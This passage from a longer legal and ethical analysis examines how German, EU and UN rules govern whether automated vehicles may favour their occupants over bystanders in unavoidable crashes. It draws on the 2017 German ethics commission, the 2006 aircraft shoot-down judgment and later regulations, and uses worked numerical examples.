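The commentary illustrates this with a highly automated car that is travelling along a hillside road when it detects several children playing there. The driver of a manual car could go over the cliff and die, or drive on towards the children and risk killing them. In an automated car, the programmer or a self-learning machine has to decide.

The commission used the example to ask who should decide, and never said what the car should do. It argued that a programmer might find the "correct" answer, but someone else would still be deciding about the occupant's death. If the state prescribed the programming, the commission said, it would be acting very paternalistically. This argument fairly describes what the occupant loses, but it leaves out the children, who don't get to decide in either case.

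The rules only partly settle this case. Rule 5 would have the car drive slowly enough on such a road that the choice seldom arises. Rule 9 bars the car from considering the children's age, and the ban on offsetting victims seems to bar it from considering their number. The children are probably non-involved, because they aren't travelling anywhere and endanger nobody, so the occupant must not sacrifice them. Under section 1.7, nobody may require the occupant to go over the cliff either. These provisions are consistent only if braking hard and staying on the road, with the children still in front, doesn't count as sacrificing them.

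Christoph Lütge, a member of the commission and a business ethicist at the Technical University of Munich, made the same point about a nearly identical case in an interview, TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*. A car on a narrow path has a cliff face on one side and a drop on the other, and a child appears too close for it to stop. Lütge answered that programmers cannot decide to sacrifice the driver and that "the only option is to brake as effectively as possible". The car would do what von Hugo wanted, but Lütge's reason is that no programmer may order anyone's death, whereas von Hugo's was that the occupant is the one the car can be sure of saving.

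All of this applies only if the car has an occupant. If the car is an empty robotaxi on its way to a pick-up, rule 7 requires it to drive over the cliff, provided that nobody is below.

### The hijacked aircraft

The offsetting ban comes from a case about terrorism. Section 14(3) of Germany's Aviation Security Act allowed the armed forces to shoot down an aircraft that somebody meant to use as a weapon against people on the ground. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* declared the whole provision void for two reasons. The federation lacked the power to authorise such military action, and shooting down an aircraft with innocent people on board violates their right to life and their human dignity. The commission took up the second reason. Article 1(1) of the Basic Law makes human dignity inviolable, and the court has long taken this to mean that the state may not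 treat a person as a mere object. If the state shoots, it treats the passengers as objects, as the hijackers already do, because it kills them "as a means to save others".

The court rejected every reply it considered. It called the suggestion that passengers consent by boarding "an entirely preposterous fiction". It did not accept the argument that the passengers would die anyway, because a life has the same protection however little of it is left, and officials on the ground could rarely be certain that the passengers would die. It also dismissed the idea that the passengers had become part of the weapon. The state has a duty to protect the people on the ground, but it can use only constitutional means.

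The court held that the right to life and human dignity don't rule out shooting down an aircraft that carries only the attackers, because they created the danger and could end it by surrendering. The provision was void even for that case, since the federation had no power to pass it. The court also left open how criminal law should treat someone who gave the order anyway. That question turns on the distinction between unlawful and culpable conduct, which later appeared in rule 8.

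The commission adopted the judgment's central argument, that sacrificing innocent people to save other potential victims degrades them to instruments. It acknowledged that this position is controversial among lawyers and philosophers but advised legislators to respect it. The judgment applies most directly to the state. An occupant-first program that von Hugo's engineers wrote on their own initiative would not have been a law, but the comparison is much closer when a statute prescribes a program or an authority approves one.

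The case also bears on whether robotaxi passengers count as uninvolved. The court described the people on the aircraft as "uninvolved, innocent people", even though they had bought tickets and boarded, because they had no part in the attack. If the commission meant the word in the same sense, a robotaxi passenger is as uninvolved as somebody on the pavement. Rule 9's reference to generating mobility risks suggests a broader idea of involvement, but the commission never explained the difference.

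### Lowering everyone's risk before anyone is a victim

Taken strictly, the ban on offsetting would stop a car from considering numbers at all, but rule 9 allows general programming to reduce injuries. The commission defended this in section 1.6 on the grounds that when a car is programmed, long before any crash, nobody knows who the victims will be. It argued that programming to minimise casualties could then be compatible with human dignity if it "reduced the risk to every single road user in equal measure", and that even the people who later died would have had an interest in it. The commission compared this to compulsory vaccination, which lowers the general risk of infection although it will harm a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand.

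Some invented numbers make the condition clearer. Suppose a region has a million people, half of whom travel mainly by car and half mainly on foot, and each person has a 10 in 100,000 chance of dying in traffic each year. Three programs would change that risk as follows.

| Program | Risk per 100,000, by car | Risk per 100,000, on foot | Deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (human drivers) | 10 | 10 | 100 |
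| A: equal reduction | 8 | 8 | 80 |
| B: everyone gains, car users most | 4 | 9 | 65 |
| C: car users gain, pedestrians lose | 4 | 12 | 80 |

Program A meets the commission's condition. Perhaps five of its 80 victims die because a car steered towards them to spare a larger group. Nobody could have identified those five in January, and the program had cut their risk by a fifth, like everyone else's. Program C causes the same number of deaths and would pass rule 2's test of a positive balance, but it fails the commission's condition because it makes car users safer by putting pedestrians at greater risk.

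Program B results in 15 fewer deaths than A and leaves everyone safer than before, so by the commission's own reasoning it was in the interest of everybody who later died. But it fails the condition as written, because car users gain six times as much as pedestrians. Either "in equal measure" is stricter than the argument needs, or the commission also cared about fairness between the groups, in which case it should have said so. The commission also didn't say whether "equal" means the same number of percentage points or the same proportion, which matters if pedestrians start with a higher risk than occupants.

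Software that minimises total risk need not reduce everyone's risk equally. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) reports that a car which balanced the risks of all road users reduced overall risk the most, by putting itself at slightly higher risk for the benefit of others. Its passengers might still be safer than with a human driver, but they would be a little less safe than in a car that prioritised its own safety. People who both ride and walk would probably benefit overall, while those who only ride have less to gain.

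The vaccination comparison also has a weakness, because no one has identified beforehand the people a vaccine's side effects will harm, whereas a swerving car's sensors have already located the person it is steering towards. The designers didn't know who this would be, but by the time the car swerves, the victim is as definite as a passenger on a hijacked plane.

### Saving the greater number

The commission seems to have seen the difficulty, because it immediately refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. It called every killing or serious injury by an automated vehicle "wrong without exception". That judgement need not keep such cars off the road, since the commission compared them to airbags. A death from an airbag that inflates wrongly is still a wrong, but the manufacturer is not liable if it did everything reasonable to minimise the risk.

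The commission wrote that a different decision may be right if several people are already in immediate danger and the only aim is to save as many innocent people as possible. In that case, it might be reasonable to demand the option that kills the fewest people. The commission had not brought its discussions of this question "to a satisfactory end" or reached a consensus in every respect, and it recommended further study.

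The idea is plausible in simple cases. A car with failed brakes is heading for five people standing close together and can steer slightly to hit only one of them. Everyone it might hit was already in danger, which wouldn't be true if it turned towards a sixth person on the pavement. But the hijacked passengers were also in immediate danger, and shooting down their plane would have saved people on the ground. If shared danger were enough to allow counting, the court would have had no reason to object on grounds of dignity.

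In the interview, Lütge replied that the commission had concluded, after much debate, that one can justify reducing the number of casualties. He said this doesn't contradict the 2006 judgment, because the plane contains "real people who we can identify", whereas a car's general programming classifies no one beforehand. That distinction is weaker than it looks, because the court struck down a statute, and when parliament passed it, the passengers on any future hijacked flight were as anonymous as the potential victims of a car's programming.

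Uncertainty is a stronger reason to treat the cases differently. Shooting down an airliner almost certainly kills everyone on board, whereas a car that steers away from a larger group might hit somebody else, who may survive. The software would be comparing probabilities of harm, as all driving requires, and a ban designed for deliberate killing doesn't suit that well. This suggests that the aircraft case was a poor starting point for most crashes, although it still applies to the rare one in which the car is practically certain to kill the person it turns towards. Lütge also pointed out that the severity of injuries matters as well as the number of people hurt, so a car that can either graze several people or fatally injure one should graze the several.

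*Risk Management Core* (2023) interprets the bans in rule 9 as prohibiting risk assessments based on dilemma situations, of the kind that Geisslinger and colleagues had proposed. This interpretation applies the ban on offsetting in full but gives little effect to the rule's permission to reduce injuries. Another engineer could cite that permission just as accurately to justify a program that counts likely injuries.

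A more basic objection is that the state must protect life, and that if it forbids cars to choose by the number of people at risk, it lets the larger group die when it could have saved them. Under the 2006 judgment, the German state may not use unconstitutional means to fulfil this duty. Countries whose constitutions protect dignity less absolutely would need another reason for the ban. The surveys add to the case against it, because most respondents in most countries want the car to save the greater number. Armin Grunwald, another member of the commission, replied in Science Media Center's *Welcher Ethik sollten autonome Autos folgen?* that neither games nor polls can show which norms are ethically permissible, since a poll taken after any terrible crime would almost certainly favour the death penalty. He is right that a majority can be wrong, but that doesn't make the commission's reading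 of dignity correct, and its own members disagreed on this question.

When the report came out, one expert quoted in Science Media Center's *Ethik-Kommission zum automatisierten Fahren legt Richtlinien vor* thought that many of the rules described rather abstract goals and left much work to do. Five years later, Kriebitz and colleagues still listed the number of victims among the open questions. They found it plausible that German law follows the court in rejecting offsetting, but asked for a clear statement and argued that companies lack the moral legitimacy to settle the matter themselves. Lütge was one of the three authors, and the paper is noticeably more cautious than he was in 2017.

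In August 2017 the federal government sent parliament an action plan that summarised rule 9 more strictly than the commission had worded it. According to the plan, programming to reduce injuries could be acceptable only within the "narrow" limits set by the bans on offsetting victims and on sacrificing the non-involved. The government promised to continue studying dilemmas and to make the principles for unavoidable crashes legally binding. But it listed only three principles: cars should avoid such situations as far as possible, put people before property and never grade people by personal characteristics. The list omitted the bans on offsetting victims and on sacrificing the non-involved.

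## How the German principles became binding law in Germany and the European Union

The Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), Germany's Road Traffic Act, gained a section 1e in July 2021, when parliament turned the government's three principles of 2017 into law. The section covers vehicles that drive themselves, with nobody at the wheel, inside an area that an authority has approved. Each vehicle must have an accident-avoidance system that does three things:

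- It aims to avoid and reduce harm.
- If it can't avoid harming one protected interest or another, it takes account of their importance, with human life as the highest priority.
- If it can't avoid endangering one human life or another, it applies no further weighting by personal characteristics.

Section 1e does not rank occupants against bystanders. An annex to a ministerial ordinance first did so a year later, and an EU regulation followed within six weeks.

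### From rule 9 to section 1e

In its bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), the government cited the ethics commission's rule 7 for the priority of life and repeated rule 9's examples of personal features. It chose to set abstract limits on what programmers may do rather than list individual dilemmas with an answer to each, because any such list would have gaps.

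The priority of life in section 1e goes further than rule 7 did. Rule 7 put people before property but left open what a car should do if hitting a parked van would hurt its own passenger. The Act requires a comparison of protected interests (*Rechtsgüter*), and the Basic Law protects life and physical integrity separately. If driving straight on would kill a pedestrian and hitting the van would only break the passenger's arm, the car should therefore hit the van. In practice the priority of life will seldom decide the choice so clearly, because a crash that might break an arm might also kill, and life is then at stake on both sides.

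Section 1e, like the government's 2017 list, omits rule 9's bans on offsetting victims against one another and on sacrificing the non-involved. A car that steers towards one person to spare five complies with the wording of the Act because it isn't weighing anybody's personal characteristics. It might still violate the Basic Law, which ranks above the Act. The government accepted that rules on dilemmas must respect human dignity and the right to life, but it didn't explain whether counting people is compatible with them. The commission said cautiously that programming to reduce injuries "may be justifiable". This has since become a duty to reduce harm, and a designer would probably have to count people to fulfil it.

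Sitting in the car does not seem to be a personal characteristic like age or gender, because a person stops being a passenger on getting out. If it were one, the Act would already forbid a car to favour its passengers.

Elsewhere, the Act does mention occupants and bystanders together. A vehicle that can't continue must stop in as safe a place as possible, to give the greatest possible safety to its occupants, other road users and third parties. The government's draft had named only other road users and third parties, so a shuttle bus with a fault could have stopped without regard to the safety of the people on board. The current text includes occupants but does not rank the three groups.

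### A sentence in an annex

In February 2022, the transport ministry (Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr) submitted a draft ordinance, *Verordnung zur Regelung des Betriebs von Kraftfahrzeugen mit automatisierter und autonomer Fahrfunktion* (2022), to the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the German states. The ministry explained that the Act needed an ordinance to fill in the technical requirements. The final version, the ministry's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), took effect on 1 July 2022.

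Its first annex gives the highest priority to the safety of all road users, uninvolved third parties and occupants, without ranking these groups. Number 1.1 requires the car to avoid a collision if it can do so by emergency braking, or by swerving without endangering anyone inside or outside it. If the car could avert a collision that would kill its occupants only by endangering the lives of others, the protection of those others may not be *nachrangig* (subordinate) to the protection of the occupants.

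The description fits a case where a lorry drifts over the centre line towards the car and the only way out is a pavement with people on it. The program may not treat those people's lives as worth less than the passengers'. The description fits less well when a child runs out from behind a van, because hitting the child wouldn't threaten the passengers' lives. But that case does fit the general label the ministry added in brackets, "unavoidable alternative endangerment of human lives".

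The ordinance also makes a dispute over who counts as non-involved under rule 9 less important. The ministry wrote of "other road users" and "uninvolved third parties" as separate groups, which suggests that uninvolved people are those who take no part in traffic. Number 1.1 protects both groups in the same way, so a pedestrian crossing against a red light and one standing at a bus stop have the same protection relative to the car's occupants, whichever of them rule 9 would have favoured.

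### Three seconds for standing passengers

The same annex divides risk between people inside and outside the vehicle much more exactly when it covers braking. Hard braking protects people in front of a bus but can throw its standing passengers to the floor. The Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr therefore assumes braking at 2.4 metres per second squared for vehicles that carry standing or unbelted passengers, and at 6 for all others.

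These figures determine which collisions a vehicle has to avoid when another road user cuts in ahead of it. Suppose a motorcyclist moves into the lane while travelling 50 km/h slower than the vehicle behind. A car with belted passengers must avoid the collision if the motorcyclist enters at least 1.41 seconds before impact. For a bus with standing passengers, the limit is 3.05 seconds. These times correspond to gaps of about 20 and 42 metres, so if the motorcyclist cuts in 30 metres ahead, the car is required to avoid the collision but the bus is not.

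The bus may brake harder than the minimum, and its operator can make up some of the difference by driving more slowly. Still, the ministry accepted a higher risk to a person outside to protect people inside, and expressed that trade-off as a number. There may be good reasons for this, since a bus can carry many people and the motorcyclist created the danger. But number 1.1 mentions neither reason, and the protection it gives people outside does not depend on headcount or fault. The EU regulation has the same limit of 2.4 for standing passengers, but it names emergencies as a reason to exceed it.

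### The European text and where it came from

On 5 August 2022 the Commission adopted rules for approving the driving systems of fully automated vehicles, European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). Whom the car protects is a matter for Annex II, under the heading of emergency operation. The system must detect the risk of a collision and brake or steer so as to minimise risks to occupants and other road users. Three further points qualify this duty:

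- Under point 2.1.1.1, when there is "an unavoidable alternative risk to human life", the system may not weigh people by personal characteristics.
- Under point 2.1.1.2, protecting the lives of people outside "shall not be subordinated to the protection of human life inside".
- Under point 2.1.2, the strategy for avoiding or softening a collision "should" take account of how vulnerable the road users involved are.

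Point 2.1.1.2, the non-subordination rule, is broader than its German counterpart because the Commission left out the description of a car escaping a deadly collision. It therefore covers the case of the child and the lorry without relying on a label in brackets.

Point 2.1.1.1 is almost certainly a translation from German. "Unavoidable alternative risk" is odd English, but it matches *unvermeidbare alternative Gefährdung* in section 1e word for word, and the German phrase was already in the bill of March 2021. Other evidence includes a diagram of safe distances at junctions in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), which amends the 2022 rules. The diagram has practically the same caption as one in the German ordinance.

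The origin of the non-subordination rule is less certain. Germany had notified a draft of its ordinance to the Commission in 2021, under the EU procedure for national technical rules, so officials in Brussels had a German text to work from. But the two final versions are only six weeks apart, and either set of drafters could have borrowed the sentence from the other. The idea may go back to the ethics commission, which wrote in 2017 that an occupant's self-protection is "not per se subordinate" to protecting the innocent. The rule makes the converse statement, that protecting others is not subordinate to protecting occupants, and together the two statements rank the groups equally.

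The Commission also received advice from an expert group chaired by Jean-François Bonnefon, who had led the 2015 surveys. In 2020 the group published twenty recommendations on the ethics of connected and automated vehicles. It wanted designers to reduce the unequal danger that pedestrians and cyclists face, and to treat dilemmas as part of the wider problem of distributing risk. Point 2.1.2 on vulnerability is close to the first idea, but the regulation contains little of the second. The recitals, where the Commission explains its reasons, mention neither the expert group nor the German ordinance, and they don't explain the non-subordination rule.

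### Equal weight is enough

The rule forbids a car to put its occupants first but doesn't require it to put bystanders first, although the Commission could have written it that way. An example with hypothetical numbers shows how much this leaves open.

A car is about to hit a cyclist. If it stays in its lane, the cyclist has a 20% chance of dying and the passenger a 2% chance. If it swerves into a wall, the cyclist's risk falls to 1%, while the passenger's rises to 15% if the wall is some way off and to 25% if it is close. The program multiplies each person's risk by a weight, adds the results and picks the manoeuvre with the lower total.

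| Weights in the program | Wall some way off (passenger 15%) | Wall close (passenger 25%) | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger counts double | Stay in lane | Stay in lane | No |
| Equal | Swerve | Stay in lane | Yes |
| Cyclist counts double | Swerve | Swerve | Yes |

With equal weights, the totals are 22 for staying and 16 for swerving when the wall is some way off, and 22 for staying and 26 for swerving when it is close. Under the rule, a manufacturer must give people outside the car at least as much weight as its occupants, and may give them more. In the second case, a car that hits the cyclist and one that hits the wall can therefore both comply.

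The point on vulnerability makes little difference here. The Commission wrote "should" there and "shall" in the points around it, so it reads as a recommendation. Equal weighting also already reflects vulnerability, since the cyclist's risk is ten times the passenger's. Someone who wanted extra weight for cyclists could cite the point in support, but couldn't show that a car without that extra weight breaks the law.

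A program that always saved the passenger, as von Hugo favored in 2016, would plainly be unlawful. A program could still lawfully follow his reasoning, that you should save the people you know you can save, as long as it applied that reasoning to everyone.

Adding up risks with equal weights can also favour the passengers, because eight people in a shuttle bus count for eight times as much as one pedestrian. Neither the EU rule nor the German ordinance prevents this, since the pedestrian is at a disadvantage because of the headcount, not because of being outside the vehicle. A strict German reading of human dignity might prevent it, and an engineer designing one shuttle for the whole Union would then have to decide whether to follow the German constitution everywhere or only in Germany.

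Programs that don't use weights are harder to judge. A car might always brake and stay in its lane when a crash is unavoidable. It never compares the passenger with the cyclist, so in one sense it subordinates neither. But it hits the cyclist in both cases above, as the unlawful program does, and the policy will repeatedly favour people inside the car, because they are usually safer in a straight-line stop than in a swerve. The rule doesn't specify whether subordination depends on the program's reasoning or its results. The German ordinance partly supports the braking car, because once a collision with someone cutting in is unavoidable, it gives braking precedence over a swerve that can no longer succeed. It also requires the car to brake with regard to the danger to its own occupants, and that passage doesn't mention the people in the other vehicle.

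It is also doubtful whether point 2.1.1.2 covers normal driving, because Annex II places it among the requirements for emergencies. A car choosing its position between a lorry and a cyclist is driving normally. For normal driving, the regulation requires appropriate distances from other road users, anticipation around pedestrians and cyclists, and the highest priority for human life. That priority doesn't determine the car's position, because there are lives at risk on both sides. A manufacturer that always kept its cars a little further from lorries than from bicycles could fairly argue that point 2.1.1.2 doesn't apply, even though this could well kill more cyclists than any decision in an emergency.

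### How an authority could check

To apply for approval, the manufacturer must submit a form describing how the system operates in an emergency, how its logic works and which acceptance criteria it meets. The manufacturer also declares that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks to occupants and other road users, but the form has no section on how the system balances the safety of the two groups.

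The declaration is a poor substitute because the European Commission defines a risk as unreasonable if the overall level for occupants and other road users together is higher than with a human driver in comparable service. Like the ethics commission's positive balance of risks, this definition combines everyone's risk into a single total. A manufacturer could therefore truthfully sign the declaration for a system that broke the non-subordination rule if passengers gained more safety than pedestrians lost.

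The authority, or a technical service working for it, then assesses the system under Annex III, which includes a set of traffic scenarios. When the car passes a scenario by stopping in time, the result doesn't show whom it would protect in a collision. A test would show that only if a collision were unavoidable and the car could still affect who was harmed, and nobody can stage that on a test track with real people.

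An examiner could test this in a simulation. In the example of the cyclist and the wall, the examiner would move the wall closer and keep everything else the same, raising the passenger's risk step by step until the car stopped swerving. A car that weighs both people equally stops swerving when that risk reaches 21%. A car that counts its passenger double stops swerving at 11.5%, and one that counts the cyclist double keeps swerving until 40%. If a car stops swerving well below 21%, its behavior needs an explanation.

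This test is only as reliable as its estimates of who would die. If the manufacturer's software overstates the danger of hitting a wall, the car will protect its passenger too often, even if the code gives everyone equal weight. The examiner would need independent estimates, and would have to decide how large an error amounts to subordination. A single neural network like Tesla's has no such weights to inspect, so the examiner would have to rely almost entirely on its simulated behaviour.

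German law gives the Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt, the federal motor transport authority, more powers to test and investigate. It must check, at least by simulation, every requirement in the ordinance that matters in the vehicle's operating area, which would include number 1.1 on almost any street. It must also try at least three settings for each scenario that the manufacturer's own analysis marks as dangerous. That could be enough to find settings on either side of the point at which the car switches between swerving and not swerving. After approval, the authority can demand access to the software and algorithms, and a company that withholds requested information commits an administrative offence.

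The ordinance sets no standard for judging whether a car favours its occupants. Its criteria cover emergency braking, staying in lane, safe distances, lane changes, cut-ins and junctions. Below certain speeds, the car must also avoid any collision with pedestrians and cyclists who cross in front of it. In 2021 the government was prepared to accept the manufacturer's declaration, for a transitional period, wherever an authority couldn't yet test a technical requirement. This was before the ordinance existed, and the government had gaps in international vehicle rules in mind, but the balance between occupants and bystanders is an obvious candidate for the same treatment.

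Checking after a crash is no easier. The EU regulation requires the car to record when an emergency manoeuvre began and ended, where it was, which software it was running and, as appropriate, the reason for the event. German law adds speed, acceleration and the weather. An investigator could use this to reconstruct what the car did, but the required data don't include the manoeuvres that the software rejected or the risks it assigned to them. Without those, it's hard to show that a car which hit a cyclist did so to spare its passenger.

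### Which vehicles the rule covers

The EU regulation applies to fully automated vehicles in three uses: carrying people or goods within a predefined area, carrying them along a fixed route between two points, and parking. It covers robotaxis and shuttle buses, but not private cars that drive themselves on the motorway while the owner stays ready to take over. For those, the Commission relies on UN Regulation 157. German law has the same gap, since none of the technical requirements for such cars in section 1a of the Road Traffic Act concerns whose life comes first. The level 3 Mercedes is such a car, so neither version of the rule applies to it.

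In 2021 the German government estimated that the law would cost citizens nothing, because it didn't expect private individuals to run fully driverless vehicles in the foreseeable future. That expectation may have made the non-subordination rule easier to adopt. The 2015 surveys had suggested that people would refuse to buy a car that might sacrifice them, but a transport company buys shuttles for other people to ride in. In Germany such a company can use a vehicle with either a national permit or an EU approval, and both routes include a version of the rule.

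Few vehicles can use the European route so far. Fully automated vehicles come to market under a small-series scheme, which exempts them from certain other approval rules as long as no type exceeds 1,500 registrations a year across the Union. A single-type fleet the size of Waymo's would use up more than two years of that allowance.

The amendment of March 2026 is the first step towards allowing larger numbers of vehicles. The European Commission said in the recitals that it had become appropriate to lift the limit, starting with automated valet parking, in which a car finds its own space in a car park. The Commission wanted extra safety requirements in place first, so the amendment adds them in a new Annex V. It leaves Annex II unchanged, including the non-subordination rule.

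The parking rules are stricter about collisions than the general ones, which is feasible at a top speed of 30 km/h. The car must avoid hitting anyone who cuts in, crosses or stands in its path. Some of these systems may operate only when no person or animal is on board, so the car has no occupants to favour. A small child's safety in the car park depends on another figure that the manufacturer specifies, the size of the smallest vulnerable road user its system can detect.

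## United Nations vehicle regulations from 2020 to 2026

The level 3 Mercedes falls outside the non-subordination rule because the EU relies on a United Nations regulation for cars of that kind. That regulation restricts when a car may swerve, but it doesn't rank occupants against bystanders. In June 2026 the same UN body adopted rules for every kind of ADS, including robotaxis in city traffic. These rules also appear not to rank one group above the other, and they leave much more to the manufacturer.

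### Two agreements

The United Nations World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, usually called WP.29, meets in Geneva and sets technical standards for new vehicles under two treaties. A standard's legal force depends on which treaty it belongs to.

Under the 1958 Agreement, the forum writes UN Regulations, mainly for places that use type approval, such as the EU, Japan and South Korea. The treaty has 62 parties, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). A draft is adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months, and it then applies to every party that hasn't opted out (United Nations notice, 2026). The parties also recognise each other's approvals, so a manufacturer whose car is approved in Japan can sell it in Germany without a second examination.

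The United States, Canada and China don't belong to the 1958 treaty, but they have joined the 1998 Agreement, as have the EU, Japan and Britain. Under the 1998 Agreement, the forum produces global technical regulations. *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), from the law-firm blog Inside Global Tech, describes these as non-binding templates that each government can choose to turn into domestic law. The agreement does not provide for mutual recognition of approvals, and American manufacturers certify their own cars, so they have no government approvals to recognise.

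### Regulation 157 and the car's own lane

The forum adopted UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, in June 2020, and the United Nations lists 57 parties that apply it. The original version limited the system to 60 km/h. The amended text, United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), allows speeds of up to 130 km/h and lane changes. The system may work only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic, so the software does not have to deal with a cyclist beside a lorry or with an oncoming lorry. But it may still encounter people walking on the motorway after a breakdown, and motorcyclists, who can legally ride there.

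The system must not cause any reasonably foreseeable and preventable collision, and it must avoid a collision whenever it can do so safely without causing another. For some situations the regulation sets precise limits. When a motorcyclist cuts in while travelling 50 km/h slower than the car, the car must avoid a collision if it has more than about 1.5 seconds before impact, a gap of 21 metres. This is close to the German limit for a car with belted passengers. For a pedestrian walking across the road, the duty to avoid a collision applies only up to 60 km/h. At higher speeds the system needs only "strategies to reduce the potential for a collision".

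Once a collision is imminent, the system must brake, as hard as necessary, and it *may* also swerve. To leave its lane, it has to meet further conditions:

- The swerve must be at least as safe "to the vehicle occupants and other road users" as braking.
- The car must not hit another vehicle or road user in its new path.
- The car must not force a vehicle in the other lane to slow down "unmanageably".

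If a stranded motorist steps into the car's lane while another car occupies the next one, the system has to brake in its lane because swerving would hit the other car, and the motorist bears whatever harm follows. If the motorist is instead standing on the hard shoulder when a lorry ahead drops its load, the system may not swerve onto the shoulder, so its own passengers bear the harm. The regulation protects the occupants in the first case and the bystander in the second, regardless of the value of their lives or the number of people in each place. The car may not direct danger at somebody who would otherwise have been safe, which is also the most workable reading of the German ethics commission's ban on sacrifice.

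A swerve into a crash barrier is harder to judge, because a barrier is neither a vehicle nor a road user. Suppose staying in lane gives a stranded motorist a 20% chance of dying and the passenger a 2% chance, while swerving into a barrier changes these to 1% and 15%. If the swerve has to be at least as safe for each person separately, the system can't swerve, because the passenger's risk rises. If the condition applies to both people together, the system may swerve, because the sum of their risks falls from 22% to 16%.

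The condition on other traffic favours the second reading, since the regulation allows a manoeuvre that makes another driver brake suddenly but manageably, which puts that driver in slightly more danger. Even on that reading, the swerve is optional. A lawyer for the motorist could cite the general duty to perform "appropriate manoeuvres" that minimise risks to occupants and other road users, but the clause on emergencies makes only braking compulsory. A manufacturer can therefore build a car that never leaves its lane in an emergency and never steers its own passenger into a barrier. It is doubtful whether the same policy would satisfy the EU's non-subordination rule.

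Regulation 157 also sets a numerical trade-off between road users in its rules on lane changes. During an ordinary lane change, the car must not make a vehicle approaching from behind brake harder than 3 metres per second squared. If the driver has ignored a request to take over and the car is trying to reach a safe stopping place, the limit rises to 3.7, and the system only has to aim to stay within it. The higher limit exposes the driver behind to more danger so that a car with an unresponsive driver can get out of the traffic, which is probably also safer for everyone else who might run into it.

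The regulation is much less exact about lane position. When another vehicle is alongside, the system adjusts its speed or its position in the lane "as appropriate", so a manufacturer can decide how much room to leave a lorry on one side and a motorcyclist on the other.

### The rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the forum adopted nearly identical requirements for automated driving systems as UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26. The parties to the 1958 Agreement that voted approved Regulation 185 unanimously. Under the 1998 Agreement, twelve parties, including the United States and China, voted for Global Technical Regulation 26 and three abstained, according to the official session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Regulation 185 isn't yet in force. The UN circulated it on 30 July, so it will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless at least 13 of the 62 parties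 object.

The new rules cover automated driving systems at level 3 and above in cars, buses and lorries. Manufacturers define the conditions in which each system may operate, and these can include streets full of cyclists. The forum could therefore no longer avoid the hardest conflicts between protecting occupants and protecting bystanders by restricting the type of road.

*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, by the law firm Sidley, quotes the main clauses on collisions from the January draft. The driving behaviour of the ADS "shall not cause a collision", and if a collision is unavoidable, the system "shall aim to mitigate its severity". The words "shall aim to" weaken the second duty. UN Regulation 171, a separate text on driver assistance written by the same forum, uses the same phrase. According to the version on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the system should generally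 meet such a requirement, but this "might not always be appropriate or achievable".

Neither clause specifies whose injuries make a collision severe. The late changes summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026) concern numbering, data recording and what the car does when it can't continue, so the severity clause probably survived as drafted. The forum's experts have also been writing a guidance document, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises in *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026). The summary lists normal, critical and failure situations among the document's subjects, but mentions no priority between people and no ban on weighing personal characteristics. It could have omitted such a rule, but Sidley and Inside Global Tech, whose corporate readers would want to know about one, don't mention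 one either.

The texts do cover vulnerable road users. One annex lists how pedestrians and cyclists behave, and in October 2026 British officials pointed out inconsistencies in the definition of safety systems that protect such road users. Manufacturers need these details to anticipate a cyclist's movements, but they don't specify how much passenger safety a car should give up to protect the cyclist.

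### What a safety case can prove

The new rules use a safety case for most of what Regulation 157 handles with formulas. The manufacturer makes a claim about its system, for example that it won't hit pedestrians who cross at night, and argues for the claim using evidence from simulation, test tracks and public roads. An approval authority, or another assessor under the 1998 Agreement, reviews the whole argument. The manufacturer must show that the system is free from unreasonable risk and, as Inside Global Tech puts it, at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. After the car goes on sale, the manufacturer has to monitor it and report dangerous events.

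This method makes sense because city traffic varies too much for any fixed set of tests to cover, and a company could tune its car to pass the tests it knew about. A safety case can also address hazards that regulators didn't foresee. Industry associations welcomed the flexibility, much of which concerns engineering questions that manufacturers are well placed to answer.

Evidence can establish how likely each person is to die, but not whose risk should count for more. To meet the severity clause, a manufacturer first has to decide what severity means. Suppose a bus can brake so hard that several standing passengers fall and break bones, or brake more gently and badly injure one cyclist. The bus should brake gently if severity means the number of people hurt, but hard if it means the worst injury anyone suffers. A company could defend either definition in a safety case, and an authority that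 disagreed would have no clause on priority to cite.

Some measures of crash severity would implicitly favour a car's occupants. Engineers often measure severity by how much a crash changes a vehicle's speed. A two-tonne car travelling at 40 km/h loses only about 1.5 km/h from the impact itself if it hits a pedestrian, but about 20 km/h if it hits a parked van of its own weight. By that measure, hitting the van is worse, although the pedestrian is far more likely to die than anyone in the car. The new rules use change of speed as a criterion for reporting crashes, which may be reasonable, but it would be a bad way to choose between manoeuvres.

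The guidance also defers to the manufacturer elsewhere. In July 2026 the drafting group revised its example of a car that fails to reach a safe state after a fault. In the new example, the standard is the response that the manufacturer defined in its safety case, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026). The group removed provisions on choosing where to stop, and postponed work on stopping places that contribute to a later collision. A car that stops in a traffic lane endangers different people from one that pulls onto a cycle path. Germany's Road Traffic Act does at least require the greatest possible safety for occupants, other road users and third parties.

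Crash reports may not reveal much about priorities either. A proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* would stop listing a collision as an example of failing to meet the requirements, because some collisions, such as those with people who appear suddenly, are unavoidable. This is fair to a manufacturer whose car had no time to stop for a child, but a car that cannot avoid a collision can still have a choice about whom to hit, and a finding that the crash was unavoidable would leave that choice unexamined.

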